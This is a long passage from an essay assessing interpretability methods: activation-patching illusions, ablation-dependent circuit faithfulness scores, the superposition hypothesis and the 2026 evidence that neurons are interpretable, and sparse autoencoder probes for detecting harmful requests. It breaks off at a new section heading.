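Wu and colleagues' main technical objection concerns the check that removes the disconnected part of a direction, which is the part that has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated their argument with a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number carries the signal, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of this direction and patched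 along what was left, the output rose only to 1.8. So a direction that Makelov and colleagues had presented as the correct one seemed to fail the check.

That figure depends on scale. The patching formula needs a direction of length 1, and the remaining part is shorter. After rescaling, the hidden numbers become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the correct direction passes. Wu and colleagues wrote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but it makes it smaller. However, the misleading direction in this network then passes too. Only one direction affects the single output, and removing the disconnected part reduces both the correct and the misleading direction to that one. The example therefore can't show whether the check is reliable in a real MLP, where hundreds of dimensions affect the output.

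The broader objection still holds. A network's activations usually vary in ways that later components do not use, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part, and finding one does not by itself prove a fault.

Wu and colleagues also regard flipping 4.2% of answers as finding nothing. They point out that the logit difference can halve without changing the model's behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 50% fall matters because circuits usually spread a signal over several components, and three such components together would flip the answer. Both arguments are reasonable, but the first is about whether the direction controls the model, and the second is about whether it would mislead someone looking for contributing parts.

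The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model return the source prompt's answer, which is little evidence of how the model recalls facts in general. In the name task, by contrast, they tested on new names, objects and sentence templates. In the conference version (2024), Makelov, Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop DAS, co-wrote both that version and the reply.

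The two sides still dispute whether a dormant pathway counts as part of the model's mechanism. On one reading, the MLP contains two signals about the name's position that normally cancel out, and the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues concede that their measurements fit this reading but find it unlikely, because near-perfect cancellation would have to occur in every MLP between two communicating heads and because the random MLP produced the same effect. They also assume that heads and MLPs are the right units of explanation. In the three-number network, a change of coordinates makes the misleading direction look correct and the correct one look like an odd addition. Calling the effect an illusion is therefore a judgement call, according to the earlier post.

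The reply does not address the random MLP, which matters more than what the direction is called. Finding the direction was not evidence that the trained layer had learned to represent the position.

### Scores that change with the ablation

Equally reasonable tests can give the same circuit very different faithfulness scores. Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into every score: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what value to insert, which positions in the text to insert it at, whether to destroy a signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

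Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for the name circuit. When Miller and colleagues varied how the test was run, they got scores above 100% and below 0%. The published account names connections between heads at particular positions, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections, a method that fits the account better, and got a median score well over 100%. Adding more prompts to the set used for the averages also raised the score.

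A circuit's score, its logit difference as a percentage of the model's, can depend on whether researchers average over prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and calculating the percentages first gave their circuit a much higher score.

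Zhang and colleagues provide a more recent comparison. Besides mean and resample ablation, they used optimal ablation, which inserts constants fitted to keep the circuit's output as close as possible to the full model's. These are their normalised faithfulness scores on the name task, where 1 matches the model:

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
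| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

With mean ablation, the published circuit is one of the two closest to the model and Edge Pruning is the furthest from it. With resample ablation, Edge Pruning is the closest and the published circuit is the furthest. A researcher who reported only one type of ablation could therefore support either ranking, depending on which type they chose. The published circuit's lower score under resample ablation isn't simply a worse result, because the circuit reproduces more of the model's errors under that method.

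Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Averages over name prompts preserve what those prompts have in common, including the fact that a name should come next, so a circuit tested with them only has to select between two names. Zero ablation removes this shared information too, so the circuit must also determine that a name is needed. The choice of ablation is therefore partly a statement of what the circuit is supposed to explain, although it looks like what Duhem called an auxiliary hypothesis about the test. "The circuit for the name task" is then an incomplete description, and a researcher who completes it only after seeing the scores can pick the version that passes.

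They also found a case where the test was clearly wrong. Tracr is a tool that compiles a short program into a small transformer, so researchers know the algorithm in advance. One such transformer calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An earlier study had used it to evaluate three automatic methods for finding circuits, and all three made mistakes when compared with the known answer.

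The answer key included a connection from the input to an attention head. According to the program, the network uses this connection only for the position of each character, which is the same in every text. Resample ablation swaps the position for an identical one, so nothing changes and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation deletes the position, which breaks the network. The answer key was based on zero ablation, while the three methods used resample ablation or approximated it. Miller and colleagues corrected the key and made all three methods work with connections, after which all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

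### Comparing a circuit with random ones

Researchers can limit this freedom by fixing a statistical test in advance. Shi and colleagues applied three strict tests. The induction circuit passed two, the docstring circuit passed one, and the greater-than and name circuits failed all three. The greater-than result is surprising because that circuit had kept the model's top answer even on the worst prompts uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso could find.

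The equivalence test may be part of the explanation. A circuit passes if it outperforms the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts, no matter by how much. A circuit that fell short of the model by a logit difference of 0.01 on every prompt would fail, while one that was 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would pass. A defender of the circuit can fairly object to this, since the flaw follows from the test's definition and doesn't depend on any circuit's result. The objection doesn't apply to the other two tests, which the name circuit also failed.

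For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues added a random path to each circuit and measured the effect of removing that path. If removing one of the circuit's own connections had no greater effect, the connection was unnecessary. In two of the circuits, they could remove 20% of the connections with little effect on how closely the circuit matched the model.

Researchers also designed looser tests that compare a circuit with random circuits. They can make these tests harder to pass by allowing larger random circuits. The tests show how often a random circuit does as well under the same ablation, which gives a score of 0.64 a point of comparison. If the ablation inflates scores generally, the random circuits' scores rise too.

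Another comparison uses a network with random weights, as in the test of the layer 8 MLP. Makelov and colleagues cite a precedent from image recognition. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that a popular class of methods for highlighting important pixels gave much the same results on trained and untrained models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical and causal inference from a network's recorded activity, which may fit more than one explanation. Its title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. An untrained network is the nearest equivalent of the salmon. If a method explains an untrained network as well as it explains a trained one, the explanation cannot be evidence of something the trained network learned.

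This control can also mislead. A layer with random weights still passes on information from earlier layers, so the search can find a usable direction there even if the trained layer has a role. Finding one shows only that the search can't be used to determine whether the trained layer has a role.

### Many explanations that pass the same test

Random controls can eliminate explanations that do no better than chance, but several may remain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate. In a network that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, they found 85 different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They also started from a proposed algorithm and searched for the parts of the network that might carry it out, and found 159 perfect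 mappings.

In their experiments, a circuit could also have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network under intervention. This is a more serious problem than redundant parts allowing different diagrams of one mechanism, as happened with the copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted. In the small networks, the criteria also failed to determine which algorithm the network implemented.

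These networks are tiny, and language models may behave differently, but a larger network has more candidate circuits, too many for anyone to list. A perfect score for one circuit is weak evidence if dozens of others would score the same, and researchers who stop at the first success will not find out whether they would. Méloux and colleagues discuss requiring an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria, which would help if rival explanations fail different ones. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) examine a further weakness of testing components one at a time. Activation patching assigns responsibility to each component separately, although interactions between components can produce part of the effect.

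In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result about causal abstraction. In this approach, a researcher proposes an algorithm and a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations. DAS searches only for linear maps, but the definition also allows nonlinear ones. Sutter and colleagues proved that if nonlinear maps are allowed, any network can be mapped to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

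A sufficiently powerful map can perform the algorithm's computation itself, much as the non-linear probes for OthelloGPT worked out the colour of a disc themselves. Restricting maps to linear ones prevents much of this but assumes that networks represent information linearly. If they sometimes don't, a linear map can fail even when the account is right. A researcher could then blame the restriction and allow a more complex map, but if the map is complex enough, the account can no longer fail. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Any limit on the map therefore needs a justification that does not depend on whether the favoured algorithm passes.

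### When blaming the test is fair

The Tracr case shows what a fair objection requires. Miller and colleagues could point to a particular connection, explain from the program why the two ablations treated it differently, and predict what would happen once the answer key and the methods used the same ablation. Their objection didn't depend on wanting a particular method to succeed, and it would have failed if the methods had still made mistakes.

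Makelov and colleagues also showed the fault independently, with the random MLP, and proposed searching in the residual stream instead. A direction there kept its effect without its disconnected part, which was not guaranteed. They were objecting to a successful test, which researchers have less reason to examine than a failed one.

The published name circuit's score of 0.644 is a harder case. A defender could say that resample ablation is unfair because the replacement prompts may mention different objects and places, which could disturb the output without affecting how the model chooses the name. This has some support, since the average mismatch between circuit and model fell sharply when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso matched the object and place. But the object does influence some of the model's choices, so removing that variation could also hide a real omission. Repeating the measurement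 with replacement prompts that change only the names would show how much of the drop comes from the objects and places. Until someone does, this objection remains a hypothesis and doesn't justify disregarding the score.

When a test is shown to be faulty, researchers must also give less weight to its earlier successes. As in the Bayesian example, the less they trust a test, the less either a failure or a pass should change their confidence in an account. Researchers who excuse a misleading result on the grounds that patching a direction in an MLP can work through a dormant pathway must also recheck every claim that rests on a successful patch of that kind. The clearest example is the claim about where facts are stored. The [problem] applies less to the OthelloGPT edits because they changed the residual stream.

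Anyone who rejects resample ablation to defend the name circuit would likewise have to retest results that nobody has a reason to dispute. The greater-than circuit's original evidence came from resample ablation, and ACDC uses it to decide which connections to keep.

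## Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

Researchers who argue about ablation and patching usually agree on which parts of a network to test. In an MLP, the obvious part to test is the neuron, but for most of the past six years many researchers have doubted that single neurons can be understood. An anomaly in an early study started the doubt, and in 2026 one of the study's authors concluded that they had misread the evidence.

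In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues treated neurons as the meaningful units of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. This worked for many neurons, such as those that detect curves, but not for others. One neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, according to a description quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay for general readers. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

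If each neuron stands for one feature of the input, no neuron should respond to several unrelated features. Olah and colleagues kept the belief that networks are built from understandable features, but gave up the assumption that every feature has its own neuron. They replaced that assumption with a new auxiliary hypothesis, superposition, which holds that a network with more features than neurons represents each feature as a combination of neurons, and that these combinations overlap, so each neuron takes part in several features. Of the six types of response, this is replacement, because directions (combinations of neurons) replaced single neurons as the units of explanation.

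The evidence that features overlap came from one circuit, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons that detect dogs. Olah and colleagues took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one explanation of it. For example, a network could store two features in two neurons by using the neurons' sum for one feature and their difference for the other. Both neurons would look polysemantic, even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

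### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out when a network benefits from overlapping its features. They treated each feature as a direction. Features at right angles don't interfere with each other, but a plane has room for only two such directions. A network that tolerates some interference can store more features, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions it can fit a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles.

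The researchers trained small networks to compress a list of features x into a shorter list h and then to reconstruct it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduced the squared difference between x and x′, counting errors on more important features more heavily.

Suppose that there are five features, each either on (1) or off (0), and that h has only two numbers. The network can arrange the five directions like the spokes of a wheel, 72° apart. If each spoke has a length of 1.2 and every offset is −0.45, the reconstruction works like this:

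- With one feature on, that feature comes out as 1. Its two neighbours would come out as 0.45, but the offset cancels this. The other two come out negative, so ReLU sets them to 0. The reconstruction is perfect.
- With two features on that are not neighbours, each mostly cancels the other, and both come out as 0. The feature between them comes out as 0.45, although it is off.

The arrangement therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually inactive. If each of the five features is active 1% of the time, only about 2% of the inputs with any active feature have two or more. If each is active half the time, 81% of all inputs have two or more active features, and the errors would outweigh the benefit.

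The trained networks followed this pattern. When features were always on, a network stored only the most important ones, one per dimension. As features became sparser, it stored more of them by overlapping their directions, starting with the less important ones. Networks without the ReLU step never overlapped features, however sparse the features were.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that, in general, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features and read each one back with a weighted sum, if no more than k are active at once. Doubling k quadruples this number of dimensions, while doubling m adds only a fixed amount. So even a small network could store a very large number of features if few of them are active together.

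Neither result shows that trained language models do this. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Predictions beyond the odd neurons

Superposition would have been ad hoc if it had explained only the neurons that prompted it, but researchers drew several further predictions from it.

One was that networks can compute with overlapped features as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that computed absolute values in this way. *Computation in superposition* describes a hand-built network that uses overlapped features to recognise valid pairs of first and last names. It also reports that a network trained on the same task used partly the same mechanism.

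The superposition hypothesis also predicts that if two networks store the same features but overlap them differently, their neurons will match poorly until the features are untangled. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026) untangled the features with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Toy networks then typically matched each other better. The match also improved between vision networks, and between vision networks and brains. This supports superposition only if a code of the same size that doesn't untangle the features fails to produce the same improvement.

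Superposition may also explain why larger language models make fewer errors. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore traced this trend to features interfering less in wider models. In their toy networks with strong superposition, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to width, and real language models follow a similar curve. Researchers already knew the trend, but nobody devised superposition to explain it, so under Zahar's rule the trend gives the hypothesis some support.

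Superposition also implies that some connections inside a network should be useless or harmful, because features that share a small space can't avoid affecting one another. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call these connections interference weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that many connections between features in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model went unused across millions of tokens. They suspected interference but had no further evidence. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer so that they could measure each connection's effect on the output and whether it helped.

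These predictions give superposition a much better record than most of the repairs to the name circuit. But the results on model width and interference weights concern the residual stream, where every layer's output has to share the same few hundred or few thousand dimensions. They don't show that MLP neurons are polysemantic for the same reason.

### From neurons to learned dictionaries

If features are combinations of neurons, researchers need a way to find those combinations, and from 2023 many used sparse autoencoders. Single neurons seemed too hard to interpret at the time. Anthropic researchers rated how well they could interpret the neurons of a small one-layer language model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. At OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Only 5,203 of these (1.7%) captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's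 activity.

The dictionaries contained features people could understand. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because a dictionary has many more entries than the layer has neurons. If one neuron represents cars in general, a large dictionary may have separate entries for different kinds of car. Those entries would be more specific than the neuron even though the neuron had never mixed unrelated things.

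### The car circuit reconsidered

Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found the car circuit in 2019. In October 2026, Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, that they had misread it. Their interpretation implied that later neurons recover the car feature from the combination of dog neurons, but Cammarata reports that nothing in the network reads that combination. He now regards the circuit as ordinary generalisation, in which the network builds new detectors from existing ones.

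It was the only circuit of this kind that *Zoom In* showed and the only one Cammarata ever saw. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second. His withdrawal is exemplary because he names the claim he is giving up and the prediction that failed. But the prediction could have been made in 2020, and researchers built a large programme on superposition before anyone publicly reported checking that prediction on the original example.

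According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, he also reinterprets the neuron that responded to cats and cars as a detector of a V shape common to both. This can be tested. If he is right, the neuron should respond to a V in pictures without cats or cars, and should stop responding to a car if someone edits out the V.

On the superposition account, neurons mix unrelated features because the network has too few neurons. Cammarata and Olah had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. In his main experiment, Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the same size and training data. By his count, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons then became easy to interpret. The network had no more neurons than before, so a shortage of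 neurons can't by itself explain why the original ones were so hard to interpret.

He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, one neuron might stand for many kinds of car, while a larger network had several neurons for specific cars.

A defender of superposition could reply that image features are not sparse enough for a network to benefit from overlapping them. The toy networks also dropped some features instead of mixing them when the features were dense. But unless someone independently measures the sparsity of InceptionV1's features, this reply is ad hoc because it would fit any result.

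### Neurons in language models

Cammarata also audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He says results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters.

Cammarata's 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that neurons have become 50 times easier to understand. The 2023 figure is the share of neurons for which an automatic explanation predicted most of the variation in activity. Cammarata's is the share of poles with one main job, judged mostly on strong activations, in a different model and with better tools.

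He attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it mixed unrelated things.

This explanation risks being too easy, since a determined person can find a chain of associations between almost any two inputs. But it can be tested against training, because the linking step has to come first. If the neuron had responded to "do it yourself" before it responded to "diy", the explanation would be wrong. Cammarata writes that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

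In a companion paper published in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, named three results that would have shown neurons to be the wrong units. Cammarata is also an author. They then tested for all three in another Qwen model:

| Result that would have counted against neurons | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Single neurons rarely have an identifiable role, and only groups or directions do | Ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9% |
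| Neurons respond strongly to many different things that no short description covers | Most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the others |
| No description is precise enough to predict when a neuron responds | Descriptions identified text that activates a neuron with 95% accuracy against random text |

They also used the descriptions to simulate each neuron's activity, token by token, where it responds strongly. Replacing the ablated neuron's activity with the simulated activity repaired 73% of the damage that their method could at best have repaired. The descriptions also helped them write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of existing text. This is a good test because a wrong description would be unlikely to lead to text that beats every example in so large a collection.

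Few case studies in this field begin with a list of results that would refute the claim. The three tests are not equally severe, though. Superposition requires features to be sparse, so finding that few activations matter for any one token does not count against it. A 2.9% increase in loss is also not negligible. If the loss started at 2.0, the model would typically give the right token about 6% less probability.

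The detection test is also easier than the 95% figure suggests, because it involves telling the right examples from random ones. A description such as "cat faces or car fronts" would work very well for this, even though the neuron it describes is polysemantic. Choosing between examples on closely related topics would be harder. The finding about roles is the most relevant of the three because it concerns whether a neuron does one thing or several. Tigges and colleagues concede, though, that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

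Shone and Dunlap, who are affiliated with Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by another method. A neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream each time, scaled by its activation, so a neuron that served two unrelated concepts would normally add a mixture of both. They found such mixtures in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier still, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* had reported that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

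However, Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the output, whereas the 2020 anomaly concerned what makes neurons respond. Their "John" neuron responds to both a password-cracking program and a Gospel writer, so it is polysemantic by the old definition, but it adds the same name each time. Tigges and colleagues made a similar change by studying a neuron's role in circuits first and the similarity of its inputs second. Both choices are reasonable, since a neuron affects the rest of the model only through its output. But a neuron can pass the new tests and still respond to unrelated things, so passing them doesn't show that the original observation was mistaken.

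### Thresholds, datasets and outside checks

All such counts depend on what a researcher regards as one concept and on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata discusses both problems. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so counting the weak activations makes it look broader. He considers a single score for a network's cleanliness a rough guide, and says he kept one mainly because early reviewers wanted a number.

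Excluding weak activations may also hide evidence for superposition. According to Elhage and colleagues, one active feature makes others look slightly active, so interference should appear mostly in weaker activations.

More fundamentally, it is unclear what counts as a single concept. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the underlying assumption that a network's computation divides into basic parts that each represent one interpretable thing. In Cammarata's vision networks, "car" is one concept in a small network and many in a large one, so a researcher could describe the small network's car neuron either as one broad feature or as several features in superposition.

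The choice of text matters too. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work as detailed but objects that people want interpretability most for unexpected behaviour, which ordinary text may not bring out. The post calls for tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, system prompts, strange tokens that disrupt models, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. A neuron with one clear role in ordinary text might have another in these cases.

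In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, an outside group, inneratom-ai (2026), checked the claim about sparsity. Tigges and colleagues had tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts, and also to one shared expert that is always on. They left the shared expert intact. inneratom-ai calculated that when the shared expert is included, Tigges and colleagues' method keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. A better way of choosing neurons could reduce this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

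The group then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss within 2.9% of normal. These are the results for the models without experts:

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
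| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

As models got larger, the share of neurons needed fell in all four families (in Gemma 3, from 37.9% to 21.5%), but the number of neurons needed rose. Someone trying to follow a large model's reasoning would therefore have more neurons to read, even if each one were perfectly clear. But the title overstates the result, because needing more neurons does not mean those neurons are polysemantic.

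The group also found that experts' neurons can look selective partly because the model has already sorted the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the model's own sorting did. The group has not yet repeated this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

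Evidence against neuron-based explanations also remains in older image networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata's supporters could blame AlexNet's old design, but to support that claim they would have to retrain AlexNet with specific improvements and show that its neurons became clearer.

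Other critics doubt that the essay changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal computation. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since someone can understand what many neurons do without understanding how the model combines them.

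Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells interpretability tools, which are worth more if customers believe that models are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Goodfire had also invested in the opposite approach. Its *Understanding and steering Llama 3* called sparse autoencoders the most successful tools of their kind and used them to steer a model. The language models in the new studies are open, so critics can repeat the measurements, as inneratom-ai has begun to do.

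### Neurons and the residual stream

Both sides may be right about different parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained models with little spare capacity overlap features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. GPT-2 small illustrates why the pressure to overlap features is greater in the residual stream. The 36,864 neurons in its twelve MLPs share the stream's 768 dimensions with the attention heads.

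Linsefors gives three other reasons. First, if features overlapped everywhere, they would interfere with each other too much. Second, the resources needed to correct the errors would probably outweigh the gain. Third, a Goodfire method that breaks an MLP's weights into active components finds fewer components than neurons, whereas superposition would suggest more. The method might miss rare components, though, which would weaken this last reason.

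Splitting the hypothesis this way narrows its scope, which is legitimate because there is a reason for the boundary. The split also fits the evidence fairly well. The studies of model width and interference weights support superposition where Linsefors expects it, and most of the 2026 evidence against superposition concerns neurons. The toy network that recognised names is an exception, since it partly computed with overlapped features.

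Superposition was therefore progressive by Lakatos's standard. It led to new predictions, and enough of them succeeded to make it a good account of what small networks can do and a plausible account of the residual stream. The evidence is much weaker for the neurons it was introduced to explain. That evidence consisted of one circuit, which one of its discoverers has now withdrawn, and ratings of neurons that later tools improved on. Researchers had good reason to pursue the hypothesis in 2022, but too little evidence to treat it as the established cause of polysemantic neurons.

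A count of clean neurons won't settle the rest of the dispute, because each side can choose its own threshold. A blind comparison could avoid this problem. Researchers would take neurons that respond to two different things and show judges one of those things. The judges would then choose the other from two options, the real one and one taken from a different neuron. A poor threshold would affect both options alike. If networks combine features arbitrarily, judges should be right about half the time, or possibly less, since features that rarely occur together interfere least. If neurons grow by recursive generalization, judges should do much better than chance.

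Another test would be to retrain the same network from different random starting weights. Arbitrary combinations should change between runs, while those based on real similarities should tend to recur.

Supporters of superposition could also look for the second circuit that Cammarata says nobody has published. They would need to find a feature that no single neuron represents, and a later neuron that recovers it from a combination of unrelated neurons. Removing only that combination should then remove the feature. Language models are a better place to search than InceptionV1, because features such as a particular person's name are rare in text, and a network gains most by overlapping rare features. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of Cammarata's 90% figure, which could include the blind comparison with little extra work.

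## Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Many researchers who gave up on reading single neurons turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If an SAE's dictionary contains the concepts a model uses, it should help with tasks outside interpretability, such as spotting dangerous requests. A team at Google DeepMind tested that prediction and found that it failed.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two steps. An encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder rebuilds x from f:

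f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
x′ = W₂f + b₂

Each entry of f is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the first term stops the encoder from producing sparse labels that don't preserve the activation. It also notes that if two features always occur together in the training text, no loss of this kind can reliably separate them.

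The penalty also makes an SAE discard information. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the feature directions have length 1 and lie at right angles. Reproducing a contribution of size 0.3 adds 0.03 to the loss through the penalty, while omitting it adds 0.09 through squared error, so the SAE keeps it. For a contribution of size 0.04, reproducing it adds 0.004 and omitting it adds 0.0016, so the SAE drops it. Some newer SAEs penalise the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations, which creates a similar trade-off.

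Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's features against. Researchers therefore often compared SAEs by how accurately each one reconstructed activations with a given number of active features.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to tell from the activations of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model whether a user intended harm. A harmful request still counted as harmful if the prompt included a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past a model's refusals.

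They compared ordinary linear probes with SAE probes, which use only a few SAE features. A linear probe can use every dimension of an activation, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. An SAE probe should have less opportunity to do so, and the team therefore expected it to hold up better out of distribution, meaning on prompts unlike those used in training. They trained on 4,046 prompts and set aside 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts, with different source datasets, different jailbreaks and different ways of making a harmful text innocuous. For example, a training prompt might only ask how many words the harmful text contained, while a test prompt might ask for the text in capitals.

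The team scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 out of distribution. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. Probes using about 20 SAE features fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but performed distinctly worse than the linear probe out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

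The team considered whether the comparison was unfair because the SAEs had learned from web text rather than conversations. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by less than 0.003 on similar prompts but by 0.048 out of distribution, where the drop was still 0.039 after fine-tuning. The SAEs had therefore discarded some relevant information, so limiting the probes to a few features wasn't the only problem.

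The comparison was slightly biased against SAEs in one respect. The team had learned from SAE features that only the harmless examples contained questions, and removed such clues before the final comparison. The linear probe might otherwise have relied on them and done worse. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could detect flaws in datasets about as well. It also found that SAE probes occasionally did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

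The failed prediction depended on an auxiliary hypothesis, that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few basic concepts. Smith and colleagues say the prediction may have failed because this hypothesis is wrong, because the SAEs learned the right concepts badly or missed some, or because the SAEs represented misleading clues as clearly as real ones. The team also became unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether SAE features are real, but more direct evidence about whether current SAEs help with detection.

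In an earlier progress update, the Google DeepMind team had named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals, but it now gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The team said the probing results alone would not have justified this change, but other groups had also reported poor results when using SAEs to steer models and to remove knowledge from them. Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs and related methods are unlikely to transform the field soon and "plausibly never will".

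### Judging methods by tasks

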